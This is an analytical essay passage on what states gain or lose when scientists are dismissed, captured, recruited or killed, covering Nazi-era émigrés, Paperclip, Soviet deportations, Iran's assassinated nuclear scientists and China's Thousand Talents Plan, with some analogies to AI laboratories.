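
The United States gained only some of the scientists Germany lost. Between 1933 and 1941 the Nazi government dismissed 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. Of these, 26 later worked in the United States and another 26 went to Britain. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) measures the contribution of those who went to the United States. It focuses on chemistry because chemists patent their discoveries, whereas much of the émigré physicists' work was secret.

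The American patent office sorts inventions into classes. Moser and colleagues compared 60 classes in which the émigrés held patents with 106 in which only other German chemists did. This accounted for any general tendency of Americans to catch up in fields where Germans were strong. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

To test whether the émigrés had simply moved into fields that were about to grow, Moser and colleagues predicted the affected classes from what the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody could have been choosing a field with emigration in mind. The estimate rose to 71%. They explain the increase by arguing that prejudice had kept many émigrés out of the most promising American fields. The chemical company Du Pont turned away Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because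 he "looked" too Jewish. The estimates are less secure than they appear, though, because they shrink noticeably when the analysis accounts for each class's existing trend.

Only 13 of the 26 chemists took out any American patents, and they alone are unlikely to have caused all the growth in 60 classes. Younger German chemists who had not yet become professors were active in the same fields, and Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors' fields partly indicate where this larger group went.

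The growth came from new people entering the émigrés' fields, not from established American inventors becoming more productive. Most of these newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Those who invented alongside the émigrés became active mainly after 1940 and continued through the 1950s. The benefit therefore took most of a decade to appear and consisted largely of work by Americans.

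The arrival of foreign scientists can also reduce the output of those already in a field. Moser and colleagues cite a study by Borjas and Doran of the Soviet mathematicians who emigrated after the Cold War. American mathematicians in the same fields published less after they arrived, possibly because the two groups were competing for a fixed amount of journal space and other resources. If an AI company's researchers are already queuing for computing power, hiring more may reduce their output in the same way, rather than bring the gains that American chemistry saw in the 1940s.

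These figures exclude the refugees' most famous contribution, their work on the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe were central to the Manhattan Project. But Waldinger notes that, according to careful quantitative work, the dismissals played only a small part in the shift of scientific leadership to the United States. American science was growing quickly before any refugees arrived.

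### Alsos and the German physicists

Many of the refugees had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, created the Alsos mission in 1943 to find out whether one existed. The historian Michael Neufeld recounts in *Overcast, Paperclip, Osoaviakhim* (2004) that Alsos had a team in Paris within days of the city's liberation, and that other American services soon copied the idea.

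In Strasbourg in November 1944, the scientific head of Alsos, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German colleague and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near having one. This answered the mission's original question, but its work continued, increasingly in order to keep German physicists and uranium away from the Soviet Union and France. In April 1945 its teams hurried into a part of south-west Germany that French troops were about to occupy, and dismantled the small experimental reactor that Werner Heisenberg's group had built there.

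The mission easily decided whom to take because prewar nuclear physics was a small field and Goudsmit knew many of the Germans personally. Ten of them, including Heisenberg, spent the second half of 1945 at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence had hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima, several refused to believe it, and Heisenberg at first greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb required.

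Groves wrote in his memoirs that Heisenberg had been worth more to the Americans than ten divisions of German troops. Yet neither the United States nor Britain gave him any weapons work, and in January 1946 he and the others returned to Germany and resumed their academic careers. The Allies gained only by keeping them from working for anybody else, and judging by the recordings, they gained less from that than Groves supposed.

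The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark treat the wartime race for these men as the start of scientist targeting (Georgia Tech, *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, 2025). The term covers capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to stop a rival from acquiring weapons.

### Operation Paperclip

The Americans and British also looked for many other kinds of specialist. From August 1944 a joint committee coordinated the search for German weapons and technology, and special units followed the advancing troops with lists of places and people. One of their best finds was the Osenberg List, a catalogue of scientists and engineers whom the German state had assigned to war work. According to *What Was Operation Paperclip?*, it turned up in a toilet at Bonn University.

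In July 1945 the American military authorized Operation Overcast, which brought selected specialists to the United States temporarily. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*, the armed services at first wanted German help against Japan, and the State Department wanted to prevent a revival of German military power. Japan surrendered within weeks, but the program grew. In March 1946 it became Project Paperclip, named after the paperclips that marked the files of the most desirable candidates. Rehman puts the eventual total at more than 1,600 people.

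By then the main rival was the Soviet Union. The historian Brian Crim told National Geographic that the United States had to keep the scientists in America to deny them to the Soviets. This lowered the standard for selection, because a scientist qualified if the Soviet Union might want him. The United States did not always have work ready for the scientists it took. Wernher von Braun, who had led development of the V-2 ballistic missile, arrived in Texas with roughly 120 colleagues. They spent several years there mostly helping American crews fire captured V-2s, and did not begin a major new missile until about 1950.

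The choice of recruits also conflicted with American policy on Nazis. In September 1946 President Truman approved an expanded program on condition that it exclude active supporters of Nazism and anyone who had been more than a nominal party member. Von Braun had been an SS officer. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp had built the V-2 in underground tunnels, and more people died making the rocket than died in attacks with it.

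Walter Jessel, a German Jew in the US Army, helped to vet Wernher von Braun's rocket team in the summer of 1945. Crim writes in *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex* (Library of Social Science) that the earliest reports were remarkably accurate about the team's arrogance, dishonesty and politics. The journalist Linda Hunt reported in 1985 that the office running Paperclip had later sent unfavourable security reports back to Germany for revision. In September 1947 von Braun's file described him as a potential security threat, and about five months later a new version said that he might not be one.

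Hunt described this as a cover-up, but John Gimbel, who studied the policy in detail, rejected the idea that a few officers had conspired. He held that senior officials had knowingly treated keeping the scientists from the Soviet Union as more important than denazification. If Gimbel is right, the altered files are a good example of securitization.

Arthur Rudolph managed production at the V-2 factory and later managed the Saturn V moon rocket program. In 1984 he left the United States and gave up his citizenship after the Justice Department investigated his part in the use of forced labour at the factory. He denied wrongdoing, no court tried him, and West German prosecutors closed their own inquiry without charges.

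### The Soviet removal of October 1946

The Soviet Union at first employed German specialists where they lived, in institutes it set up in its occupation zone. Thousands of Germans worked there reconstructing missile drawings, engines and production lines. Early on 22 October 1946, Soviet troops and police woke specialists in rockets, aircraft, optics and electronics across the zone and put them on trains going east with their families and furniture. Rehman quotes an estimate of about 3,000 specialists, while other historians say about 2,200. Most already worked in enterprises under Soviet control, so the officials who compiled the lists of people to take knew what each could do.

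Most of the nuclear specialists had gone to the Soviet Union in 1945, some of them under contract. Hundreds of Germans eventually worked on the Soviet nuclear program near Sukhumi on the Black Sea and at other sites. The chemist Nikolaus Riehl showed Soviet industry how to produce pure uranium metal in quantity, which was probably the most important German contribution to the first Soviet bomb. A group at Sukhumi that included the Austrian Gernot Zippe developed a simple and efficient gas centrifuge for enriching uranium.

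About 150 rocket specialists, under the engineer Helmut Gröttrup, ended up on an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. They helped Soviet crews launch V-2s in 1947 and correct a guidance fault. In 1948 the Soviet Union flew its own copy, the R-1. Soviet managers then asked the Germans to design larger missiles. They studied the designs and took what they wanted, but did not build the missiles and told the Germans little about Soviet engineers' work. They began sending the Germans home in 1951, and Gröttrup left in 1953. In 1957 Sergei Korolev's Soviet team launched the first satellite on a rocket of its own design.

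The Soviet Union lost control of technical knowledge when it sent these specialists home. Zippe was free to leave in 1956 and found that Western centrifuge research lagged behind what he had helped to build at Sukhumi. He reproduced the machine at the University of Virginia, and it became the basis for much of the centrifuge development that followed. The United States thus obtained a Soviet design through a man whom the Soviet Union had taken from the Germans.

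### How much the captured experts mattered

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our German Scientists* states that none of the victorious Allies could match the German rocket engineers, which is true of large liquid-fuelled rockets in 1945. The popular account adds that the United States took the best team and that this team put Americans on the Moon. Germany's lead does not show, however, that von Braun's group was irreplaceable.

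Neufeld's work qualifies this story. He calls the V-1 cruise missile and the V-2 "ultimately ineffective" as weapons. *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995) explains the V-2 largely by the German army's willingness to pay for an enormous laboratory years before any other country did. If so, much of Germany's lead came from money and organization, which a rich country could supply for itself. According to Warrior Maven's *Did Nazi Germany's Technology Turn America Into a Military Superpower*, Americans held an almost mythic view of German industry while the United States was moving ahead by many objective measures.

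The Soviet case is the best test of how much the captured Germans mattered. The Soviet Union took fewer of the senior rocket designers than the United States did, kept them away from its main projects and sent them home, yet it reached orbit first. The Germans, their drawings and the captured rockets probably saved Korolev's engineers a few years at the beginning, but made little difference after that. In the United States, von Braun's team built the rocket that launched the first American satellite and led work on the Saturn V, though by then they were directing thousands of American engineers. A separate American team designed the Atlas, the country's first intercontinental missile.

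Rocketry is also an unusual example. Douglas O'Reagan, in *Stealing Nazi Science*, points out that Paperclip was a small part of a much larger set of Allied programs to collect "intellectual reparations" from Germany, many of which targeted ordinary industrial and academic research. American and British teams copied patents, laboratory reports and factory processes on a huge scale. The Soviets estimated that what the Western Allies took was worth $10 billion, and Gimbel, in *Science, Technology, and Reparations* (1990), thought that figure might not be far wrong.

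O'Reagan is more doubtful about the value of the German documents. His book *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019) describes companies that obtained German reports and found them hard to use without the people who had done the work. This fits the importance of tacit knowledge in weapons design. Gimbel and O'Reagan are partly measuring different things, since a process may have cost Germany far more to develop than it was worth to a foreign company with only a written description.

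Sometimes the victors could use German documents without the scientists who wrote them. In May 1945 a Boeing engineer, visiting a German research institute with an American scientific mission, read wind-tunnel data showing the advantages of swept-back wings at high speed. He wrote to his colleagues in Seattle, and Boeing redesigned its new jet bomber, the B-47. Boeing already had excellent aerodynamicists and its own wind tunnel, so it needed only the results. An American, Robert Jones, had independently worked out the same principle a few months earlier. Captured knowledge was easiest to use where researchers had nearly reached it themselves, but there it also saved the least time.

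### What could apply to AI laboratories

The lasting damage to German departments depended on how universities hired. A department had a small number of permanent posts, could not offer an exceptional physicist ten times the usual salary, and worked under a government that had excluded many of the best candidates. An AI company that loses a researcher can offer a replacement very high pay within a week. Waldinger's finding of decades of decline is therefore a poor guide to what happens when one company loses a few people.

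The dismissals of 1933 are a better guide to what happens when a country drives out a whole category of researchers. Every employer then loses people at once, and no salary brings back those whom the law or the police have made unwelcome. Chinese-educated researchers made up 38% of the top group of AI researchers in the United States in 2022. If the country drove out most of them, it would lose a larger share than the 15% that German universities lost, although American companies would still have their machines.

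The finding most likely to hold in an AI company is that a departure hurts close collaborators more than other colleagues. Studies using different methods found this in German physics in the 1930s and in American medicine half a century later. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because those were small teams. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their results to "big science", where expensive equipment concentrates a field in a few very large groups. A frontier model with hundreds of contributors is closer to big science. Most of them would hardly notice one person's absence, while the three or four working on the same training problem might lose months.

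It is less clear whether outsiders would revive a line of AI research after its leader had gone. In the life sciences, they could read everything the dead scientist had published and apply for the same grants. In AI, outsiders cannot take up a method that a company keeps secret, and few could afford the computing power needed.

The émigré chemists increased American invention, but slowly, because the effect depended on new people entering a field and learning it. Much of the increase came after 1940. A government that recruits foreign AI researchers because it expects the next two years to be decisive would benefit mainly from the work those researchers do themselves. The case for recruiting them is stronger if the contest lasts for decades.

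The captures of 1945 and 1946 depended on total defeat. The victors controlled the territory, the archives and the food supply, and could question people for months before deciding whom to take. No state has that kind of access to a rival's AI companies. But a company could use a peaceful version of the Soviet method by hiring a foreign researcher for two or three years, having its own engineers repeat the work alongside her, and then managing without her. This works only if those engineers are good enough to learn from her, and DeepSeek's mostly home-grown team shows that China has such people.

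It also leaves the company with the problem the Soviet Union had with Zippe, since the researcher can take what she learned there to her next employer. Soviet officials tried to prevent this by moving nuclear specialists to unclassified work for up to two years before letting them go, so that their knowledge would be out of date. An AI researcher's knowledge might be out of date after a few months.

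## The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

The Allies could capture German scientists in 1945 because they had defeated Germany. A state that wants to stop a rival's weapons program without conquering the country cannot do that, and a few governments have threatened or killed the scientists instead. Iran is the most recent case and by far the best documented.

In an article that Georgia Tech republished, Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, the political scientists who defined scientist targeting, report nearly 100 instances of it between 1944 and 2025. The total includes captures, threats and injuries as well as deaths. At least four states (the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union) targeted scientists working for nine national programs. Since 1950 the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran. Because most of these operations were covert,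 any such dataset will probably miss some killings that passed for accidents and count some accidents as killings.

### Egypt and Iraq

In the early 1960s West German engineers were building rockets for Egypt, and Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, tried to drive them out with threats and attacks. In 1963 a Swiss court convicted two men working for Israel of trying to pressure one engineer through his daughter. The West German government then encouraged the engineers to take jobs at home, and most left Egypt within a few years. It is hard to say whether the threats or the jobs did more to make them leave.

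In June 1980 an unknown attacker in Paris killed Yahya el-Mashad, an Egyptian physicist who worked for Iraq's nuclear program. Many writers blame the Mossad, but Israel has never acknowledged the killing and the French police never solved it. Jordan and Whitlark write that the Mossad allegedly bombed an Italian engineer's home and his firm that year, as a warning to Europeans who were helping Iraq. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's reactor. Iraq responded with a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium and still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

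Both campaigns mainly pressured foreigners, who could go home, whereas Iran's nuclear scientists are mostly Iranians working for their own state and have nowhere obvious to go. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, recommends a peaceful alternative like the science centre that the United States and others set up in 1992, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work so that poverty would not tempt them to sell what they knew. That centre operated with the agreement of the scientists' own governments, which Iran is unlikely to give.

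### The killings before 2025

The first scientist in the series to die was the physicist Ardeshir Hosseinpour, in January 2007, and the cause of his death is disputed. Iranian officials called it a gas accident, but a private American intelligence company blamed the Mossad.

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men with links to the nuclear program: Masoud Alimohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. A fifth man, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, survived an attack on the day Shahriari died and soon afterwards became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. Iran blamed Israel and sometimes the United States. The United States denied involvement, and Israel neither confirmed nor denied it.

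Iran hanged Majid Jamali Fashi in 2012 for Alimohammadi's murder, after he had confessed on television to working for the Mossad. Such confessions are poor evidence. Maziar Ebrahimi, who had also confessed on television to a part in the killings, told BBC Persian in 2019 that interrogators had tortured him into confessing.

In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence agencies regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear weapons work. Iran again blamed Israel, which again did not claim responsibility. Many writers, including Padovan in *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, state as fact that the Mossad was behind the killings of 2010 to 2012. They are probably right, although no court outside Iran has tested the accusation.

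Counts of these deaths differ. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025) gives six before June 2025, which would fit the four men killed from 2010 to 2012, Fakhrizadeh, and one disputed death such as Hosseinpour's. Jordan and Whitlark say attackers killed ten between 2007 and June 2025. They do not list the ten, but presumably they accept more of the doubtful deaths or count people further from the core of the program. Assessing how much the killings achieved first requires deciding who was a nuclear scientist and which deaths were attacks.

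### June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day air campaign against Iran, which the United States joined on the tenth day. On 14 June the Israel Defense Forces announced that they had killed nine senior scientists and experts, whom they named, and called the deaths a significant blow to Iran's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction (IDF, 2025). Israel had never before openly claimed such killings in Iran. Jordan and Whitlark regard the open claim, the killing of several scientists at once and the simultaneous bombing of nuclear sites as breaks with the past.

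An Israeli commander who helped plan the killings told Frontline for its television documentary *Strike on Iran* (2026) that Israel had started with a list of about 100 scientists and picked those it considered most valuable. Israel had been preparing for years.

The count for June 2025 grew from nine to 19 as the definition widened:

- nine: the scientists whom the Israeli military said it had killed in its first attacks
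- eleven: the military's later list, which covers the whole war
- at least 14: the figure that Israel's ambassador to France gave, according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025)
- 19: everyone whom the Institute for Science and International Security could identify, meaning the eleven on the Israeli list and eight more from Iranian media

The Institute for Science and International Security found no evidence that any of those eight had worked on nuclear weapons. One was an antenna specialist and another was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list. Iranian sources described two as AI specialists. One of these apparently died because a building opposite his home exploded, and the sources disagree about the other's identity. The 19 dead are therefore people whom at least one source has called scientists, and Israel has named only eleven of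 them as targets.

None of these figures includes the scientists' neighbours. Frontline's reporter visited an apartment building where Israel had killed Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a physicist who ran a large university. A microbiologist who lived three floors below him had lost his daughter, son-in-law and grandson. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, cites a local official who said that a strike on another scientist's home killed nine people and injured 33. Lawyers disagree about whether the scientists were lawful targets.

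### How the killings could slow a program

Israel's ambassador, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that the dead men "basically had everything in their mind", and that losing the whole group had set Iran back by "quite a number of years". His claim depends on the men having had tacit knowledge that was lost with them. Evidence from the Institute for Science and International Security gives this some support. Nine of the eleven had worked on the Amad Plan, the organized weapons program that Iran ran until 2003, and they included specialists in explosives and in the computer simulation of nuclear weapons. Few other Iranians probably had comparable experience.

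The outside experts in the same Arab News report were less impressed. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, thought Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who would eventually finish the job. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear arsenal, said that enriched uranium matters most because the rest is reasonably well known. He may be underrating the difficulty of the rest, given how long the Soviet Union took to copy a bomb from a detailed description. But he is right that a program short of uranium gains little from more weapon designers.

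The formula for research progress gives a rough range for the effect of the killings. If the hundred people on Israel's first list did all the relevant work and 14 of them died, the exponent of 0.8 from the German university departments implies that progress would fall by about 11% if all the scientists were equally useful, and by about 43% if the 14 had been doing half the work. But a bomb, unlike a flow of research papers, works only if every part does. If the dead were the only people who understood one part, the project would stop until somebody else had learned it.

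The second claim is about the six of the eleven who were senior managers at SPND, the defence ministry organization that took over from the Amad Plan. The Institute argues that only a few people in such a secretive program would have known the latest work and how the parts fitted together. This is an inference, but a sensible one, because a program that limits what each person knows to protect itself from spies has to rely on the few who know about all the work. If Hymans is right that management decides whether nuclear programs succeed, these six were a greater loss than the specialists.

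The killing of Fakhrizadeh in 2020 was an earlier test of this claim, since nobody had managed more of the program than he had. The French analyst Lova Rinel, quoted in Arab News, said that his death delayed the program without ending it and was more symbolic than strategic. By contrast, Zarka argued that Iran would have had a bomb long ago without its repeated setbacks, though he did not say that Israel had killed Fakhrizadeh. Neither Rinel nor Zarka offered a way to check these claims.

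Fear is the third mechanism. During the war Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informants. Zarka said that people whom Iran asks to join a future weapons program "will think twice about it". *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, adds that Israel had infiltrated the Iranian state so thoroughly that recruits would find it hard to trust their colleagues. Recruits also have reason to fear Iran's own government, which in August 2025 hanged Roozbeh Vadi after a court convicted him of passing information to Israel about one of the dead scientists.

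Padovan reports that Iran moved surviving scientists and their families into guarded villas and replaced those who had been teaching at universities. If so, the threats probably harmed the training of new scientists as well as current work.

Some evidence suggests that the fear had limits. In March 2026 the Israeli military said it had followed nuclear scientists to a secret site on the edge of Tehran and destroyed the site. It said the scientists' work there could help Iran resume weapons development. The Jerusalem Post (2026) called this Israel's first public statement that Iran had made progress in restoring such work since the June war. The claim comes from one side in a war, and no inspector has confirmed it. If it is true, at least some scientists had gone back to work nine months after Israel threatened to kill anyone who did.

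Of the four mechanisms, fear would probably carry over most strongly to AI. An Iranian physicist who refuses secret work may have to justify the refusal to the security services. An engineer at an AI company can resign and find a well-paid job elsewhere within weeks, so a threat too weak to make most scientists leave an Iranian laboratory might still lead some engineers to quit a private one.

The last mechanism is the destruction of records. According to Padovan, Mossad agents removed Iran's nuclear weapons archive, 110,000 documents, from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The Institute for Science and International Security says that Israel destroyed a copy of the archive in June 2025, apparently in the basement of SPND's headquarters. Killing experts and destroying records should do more harm together than separately, because a successor who lost one source could still learn from the other.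 Fitzpatrick made a similar point about scientists and buildings, saying that attacking both sets a program back further.

One reason for doubt comes from the archive, which contains notes of meetings in 2003, when Iran was closing the Amad Plan and hiding what remained. Tehranchi told his colleagues to document everything they had done, and Alimohammadi said they should not lose good staff. The program's leaders had therefore been planning for the loss of knowledge for more than twenty years when Israel killed Tehranchi. Nobody outside Iran knows how many other copies of their records they made.

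### Whether 2025 was different

The Institute, run by former UN inspector David Albright, accepts that Iran could absorb the earlier killings. It argues that June 2025 was different because Israel simultaneously killed eleven senior people (average age 60), warned others not to replace them, and destroyed records, laboratories and workshops. The Institute also argues that people can forget or lose knowledge, despite the common claim that it cannot be destroyed, and that anyone who works on an Iranian bomb in future will know less than the men who died and face a greater risk.

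This is the strongest case anyone has made for the killings, and much of it is persuasive. But the average age only partly supports it. Men of 60 had decades of experience that nobody could replace quickly, but they were also close to retirement, so Iran would have needed successors within a few years anyway. Ten of the eleven had held university posts, and several had supervised many students. Albright's own organization was also less confident at first. In *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, Albright and Faragasso wrote only that the loss of the scientists had disrupted Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons in the short term.

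Jordan and Whitlark argue that killing scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to end one. There may be thousands more scientists inside Iran. The killings can also turn the dead into martyrs, strengthen support for the government and make it want the weapon more. Thousands of people attended the funerals of Tehranchi and Abbasi-Davani, whom Israel had killed on the same night, and Iran buried both men beside military commanders.

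Iranian officials have given inconsistent accounts of the effect of the killings. One said that hundreds of nuclear scientists could replace the dead. The head of the Atomic Energy Organization told Frontline that the killings had had "zero impact" because the men were university lecturers who did not work for his organization. If the men had no role in the program, it would not need to replace them. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the dead had been professors, said that Iran could fill the gap they left, but that it would take time. His statement is the most believable of the three because it admits some damage.

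The evidence that killings harden a government's resolve is weaker than it first appears. Agahi points out that after Fakhrizadeh's death in 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20%, more advanced centrifuges and less inspection if sanctions continued. But members had drafted the bill before he died, mainly in response to the sanctions the United States had reimposed in 2018. His death probably made the law pass faster. Iran's next large step, enrichment to 60% in April 2021, came days after sabotage at its Natanz plant, and no scientist's death prompted it.

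### After June 2025

*Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects widely varying estimates of how far the strikes set the program back. A leaked report by the American Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at perhaps a few months. The Pentagon soon said one to two years, and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years". The estimates differed partly because people were answering different questions. As CSIS explains, rebuilding the entire program would take far longer than making a single bomb from whatever survived.

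Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that, before the June war, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months if it chose to. After the war, the agencies estimated about nine months to a year. By these estimates, the bombing and the killings together added roughly six months, much less than the "number of years" that Zarka credited to the killings alone.

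The agencies may have underestimated the effect of the deaths. The journalists mention the killings among the reasons Iran might be further from a bomb than the official estimate suggests. Albright told them that the loss of know-how had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. His point is reasonable, because an inexperienced team might assemble a device on time without knowing whether it would explode, and a government might hesitate to rely on such a device.

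A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran during negotiations over its nuclear program. The IDF (2026) announced that its opening strike had killed the head of SPND and one of his predecessors. On 12 March, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Israel had killed a top nuclear scientist and hit several others. The Associated Press (2026) initially reported that several scientists had been killed, then corrected its report. Netanyahu later announced the deaths of two more scientists, according to Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026).

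After two months of war, the American estimate was still nine months to a year, despite these further killings. Sources interviewed by Slattery and colleagues said this was partly because American forces had mainly attacked conventional military targets, and analysts pointed out that Iran still had its enriched uranium. The American agencies apparently did not think the loss of two heads of the weapons organization and at least one leading scientist was enough to change the estimate.

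The second war is evidence that the June attacks had not removed the danger for many years, since the two governments would otherwise have had less reason to go to war again eight months later. Frontline and its partners at *The Washington Post* found no sign in satellite pictures that Iran had started large-scale rebuilding at its main nuclear sites before the second war. That would be expected if the killings had crippled the program, but also if Iran feared more bombing or had not decided to rebuild.

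Some former Israeli officials doubt that force has solved the problem. ynet's *There's no single component* (2026) reported in July on a conference where Avner Vilan, a former security official, said that Iran still had about 450 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, surviving centrifuges and the expertise to continue. Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Mossad, said that the dominant voices in Iran now call nuclear weapons a necessity. Neither has an obvious reason to flatter Iran. But by then Iran had also been at war for months and had lost its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had publicly forbidden nuclear weapons, so the deaths of a couple of dozen scientists can explain only a small part of this shift in attitude.

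No one outside Iran can now observe the program closely. An Iranian law that took effect in July 2025 forbade cooperation with international inspectors until Iran received assurances about the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. In November 2026 the inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. They also did not know the exact location of one enrichment plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The killings therefore helped to cut off the information needed to judge their effect on the program.

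### Why nobody can isolate the effect

Better access would not show how much the killings achieved by themselves, because Israel never relied on killing alone. The attacks of 2010 to 2012 overlapped with Stuxnet, a computer program that Israel and the United States used to destroy about 1,000 centrifuges, and with the tightest sanctions Iran had yet faced. Fakhrizadeh died in the same year as an explosion at a centrifuge assembly plant. In June 2025 the bombing destroyed the plant that turned enriched uranium into metal, an essential step towards a bomb. Albright and Faragasso expected the loss of the plant to create a bottleneck even without the other damage. The scientists killed that month would have had no metal to work with if they had survived, and a new plant would have had fewer experienced people to use it, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate.

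It is also unclear what the killings were meant to delay. American intelligence agencies believe that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts think it secretly continued parts of the work. If Iran's leaders chose to stay close to having a bomb without building one, as many states with nuclear latency have done, then Iran's lack of a bomb in 2020 or 2025 reflects that choice. Zarka's claim that Iran would otherwise have had a bomb long ago holds only if it was trying to build one all along.

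Iran offers no comparison like the one between German university departments after 1933, because it has one weapons program and Israel targeted the scientists it thought mattered most. Jordan and Whitlark's larger dataset helps less than its size suggests, because its nearly 100 instances concern only nine programs, and states tend to attack the programs that worry them most. A program that advances after an attack may already have been strong, and one that fails may have done so because of sanctions or bad management.

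A narrower study might still be possible. Most of the eleven men published in ordinary scientific journals, so an economist could compare their co-authors with similar Iranian scientists before and after June 2025, as Azoulay and colleagues did with American medical researchers. But a drop in the co-authors' output would be hard to interpret, because they might have lost a source of ideas, left the field out of fear, or moved to secret work on the bomb.

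## China's recruitment of scientists and the American investigations that followed

A government that wants another country's scientists usually tries to hire them. China has done this on a large scale since 2008, mostly by approaching Chinese scientists who work abroad. From 2018, the United States investigated many scientists with ties to China. Critics of those investigations often bring up Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist whom the United States drove out in 1955.

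### Qian Xuesen

Qian left China for the United States in 1935, earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory there. In 1945 the American military gave him a colonel's rank and sent him to Germany, where he questioned Wernher von Braun. By 1949 he was Caltech's professor of jet propulsion.

In June 1950 the Army withdrew Qian's security clearance because officials believed he had been a Communist. He had gone to meetings of a Communist group in Pasadena before the war, but he denied having joined the party. Customs officers seized papers he was sending to China, and examiners found nothing classified in them. The government based its case for deporting him on his alleged party membership and never charged him with spying, although Rehman describes the accusation as espionage.

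Immigration officials ordered Qian's deportation, then kept him in Los Angeles County for five years so that his knowledge would be out of date before China could use it. Soviet officials similarly held back German nuclear specialists before sending them home in the 1950s. The delay probably achieved less in Qian's case, because his value did not depend on a few secrets. He understood aerodynamics, control systems and how Americans organized large research projects, and little of that became outdated in five years. Dan Kimball, a Navy official who had tried to keep him in the country, called the expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian spent part of the five years writing *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), which became a standard textbook on automatic control. He left in September 1955, while China was releasing captured American airmen.

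In 1956 Qian became the first director of the Fifth Academy, the Chinese defence ministry's new missile institute. The Soviet Union helped a great deal, supplying its R-2 missile, a descendant of the V-2, along with drawings and advisers. China launched its own copy in November 1960, a few months after the advisers left. The first Chinese-designed missile failed in 1962 and flew successfully in 1964, and in 1966 China fired an improved version with a live nuclear warhead.

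Historians tend to credit Qian with organizing this work more than with inventing any particular missile. Iris Chang's biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), describes him setting up institutes, advising China's leaders and teaching young engineers who had never seen a rocket. Official Chinese biographies, some written by his secretaries, portray him as almost miraculous.

Without Qian, China would still have had the Soviet missile, other engineers with American training, and Nie Rongzhen, the organizer whom Hymans credits with much of the bomb program's success. Two of those engineers, Ren Xinmin and Tu Shou'e, had returned from the United States in the 1940s without being expelled, and both became chief designers of Chinese rockets. Of the 23 scientists whom the government honoured in 1999 for the bomb, the missile and the first satellite, 21 had studied abroad. China would very probably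 have built its missiles anyway, perhaps several years later and with more failures. Qian would have been hardest to replace in 1956, when the program had almost nothing besides a scientist the leadership already trusted.

### The Thousand Talents Plan

China later sent far more students abroad, and most of the best stayed there. About 87% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2005 and 2015 said they intended to remain in the United States, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy.

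The Communist Party's personnel department launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to bring Chinese scientists back from abroad. The main track was for people under 55 who held a professorship or a senior technical post overseas. Most recruits were of Chinese origin, though a separate track later admitted foreigners. The state paid each recruit a one-off subsidy of a million yuan (about $150,000), and the host university usually added a laboratory, research money, housing and help with children's schooling. By 2017 China had recruited more than 7,000 people through the plan, according to a 2019 staff report for the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

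Recruits didn't always have to move. A short-term track involved about two months a year in China, and Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) notes that the plan often allowed or even encouraged recruits to keep their American posts. This suited both tenured professors, who would rarely resign for an untested job in another country, and Chinese universities, which could gain a well-known name and some teaching for a modest fee. But a professor might have promised the same months to two employers. American agencies also required grant applicants to report other posts and funding, and some recruits did not.

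The chemist Charles Lieber, who chaired his department at Harvard, signed a Thousand Talents contract with a university in Wuhan that offered him up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal officials about the arrangement and of hiding income from the tax authorities. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets. A judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail and six months of house arrest, and in 2025 he took a full-time post in Shenzhen.

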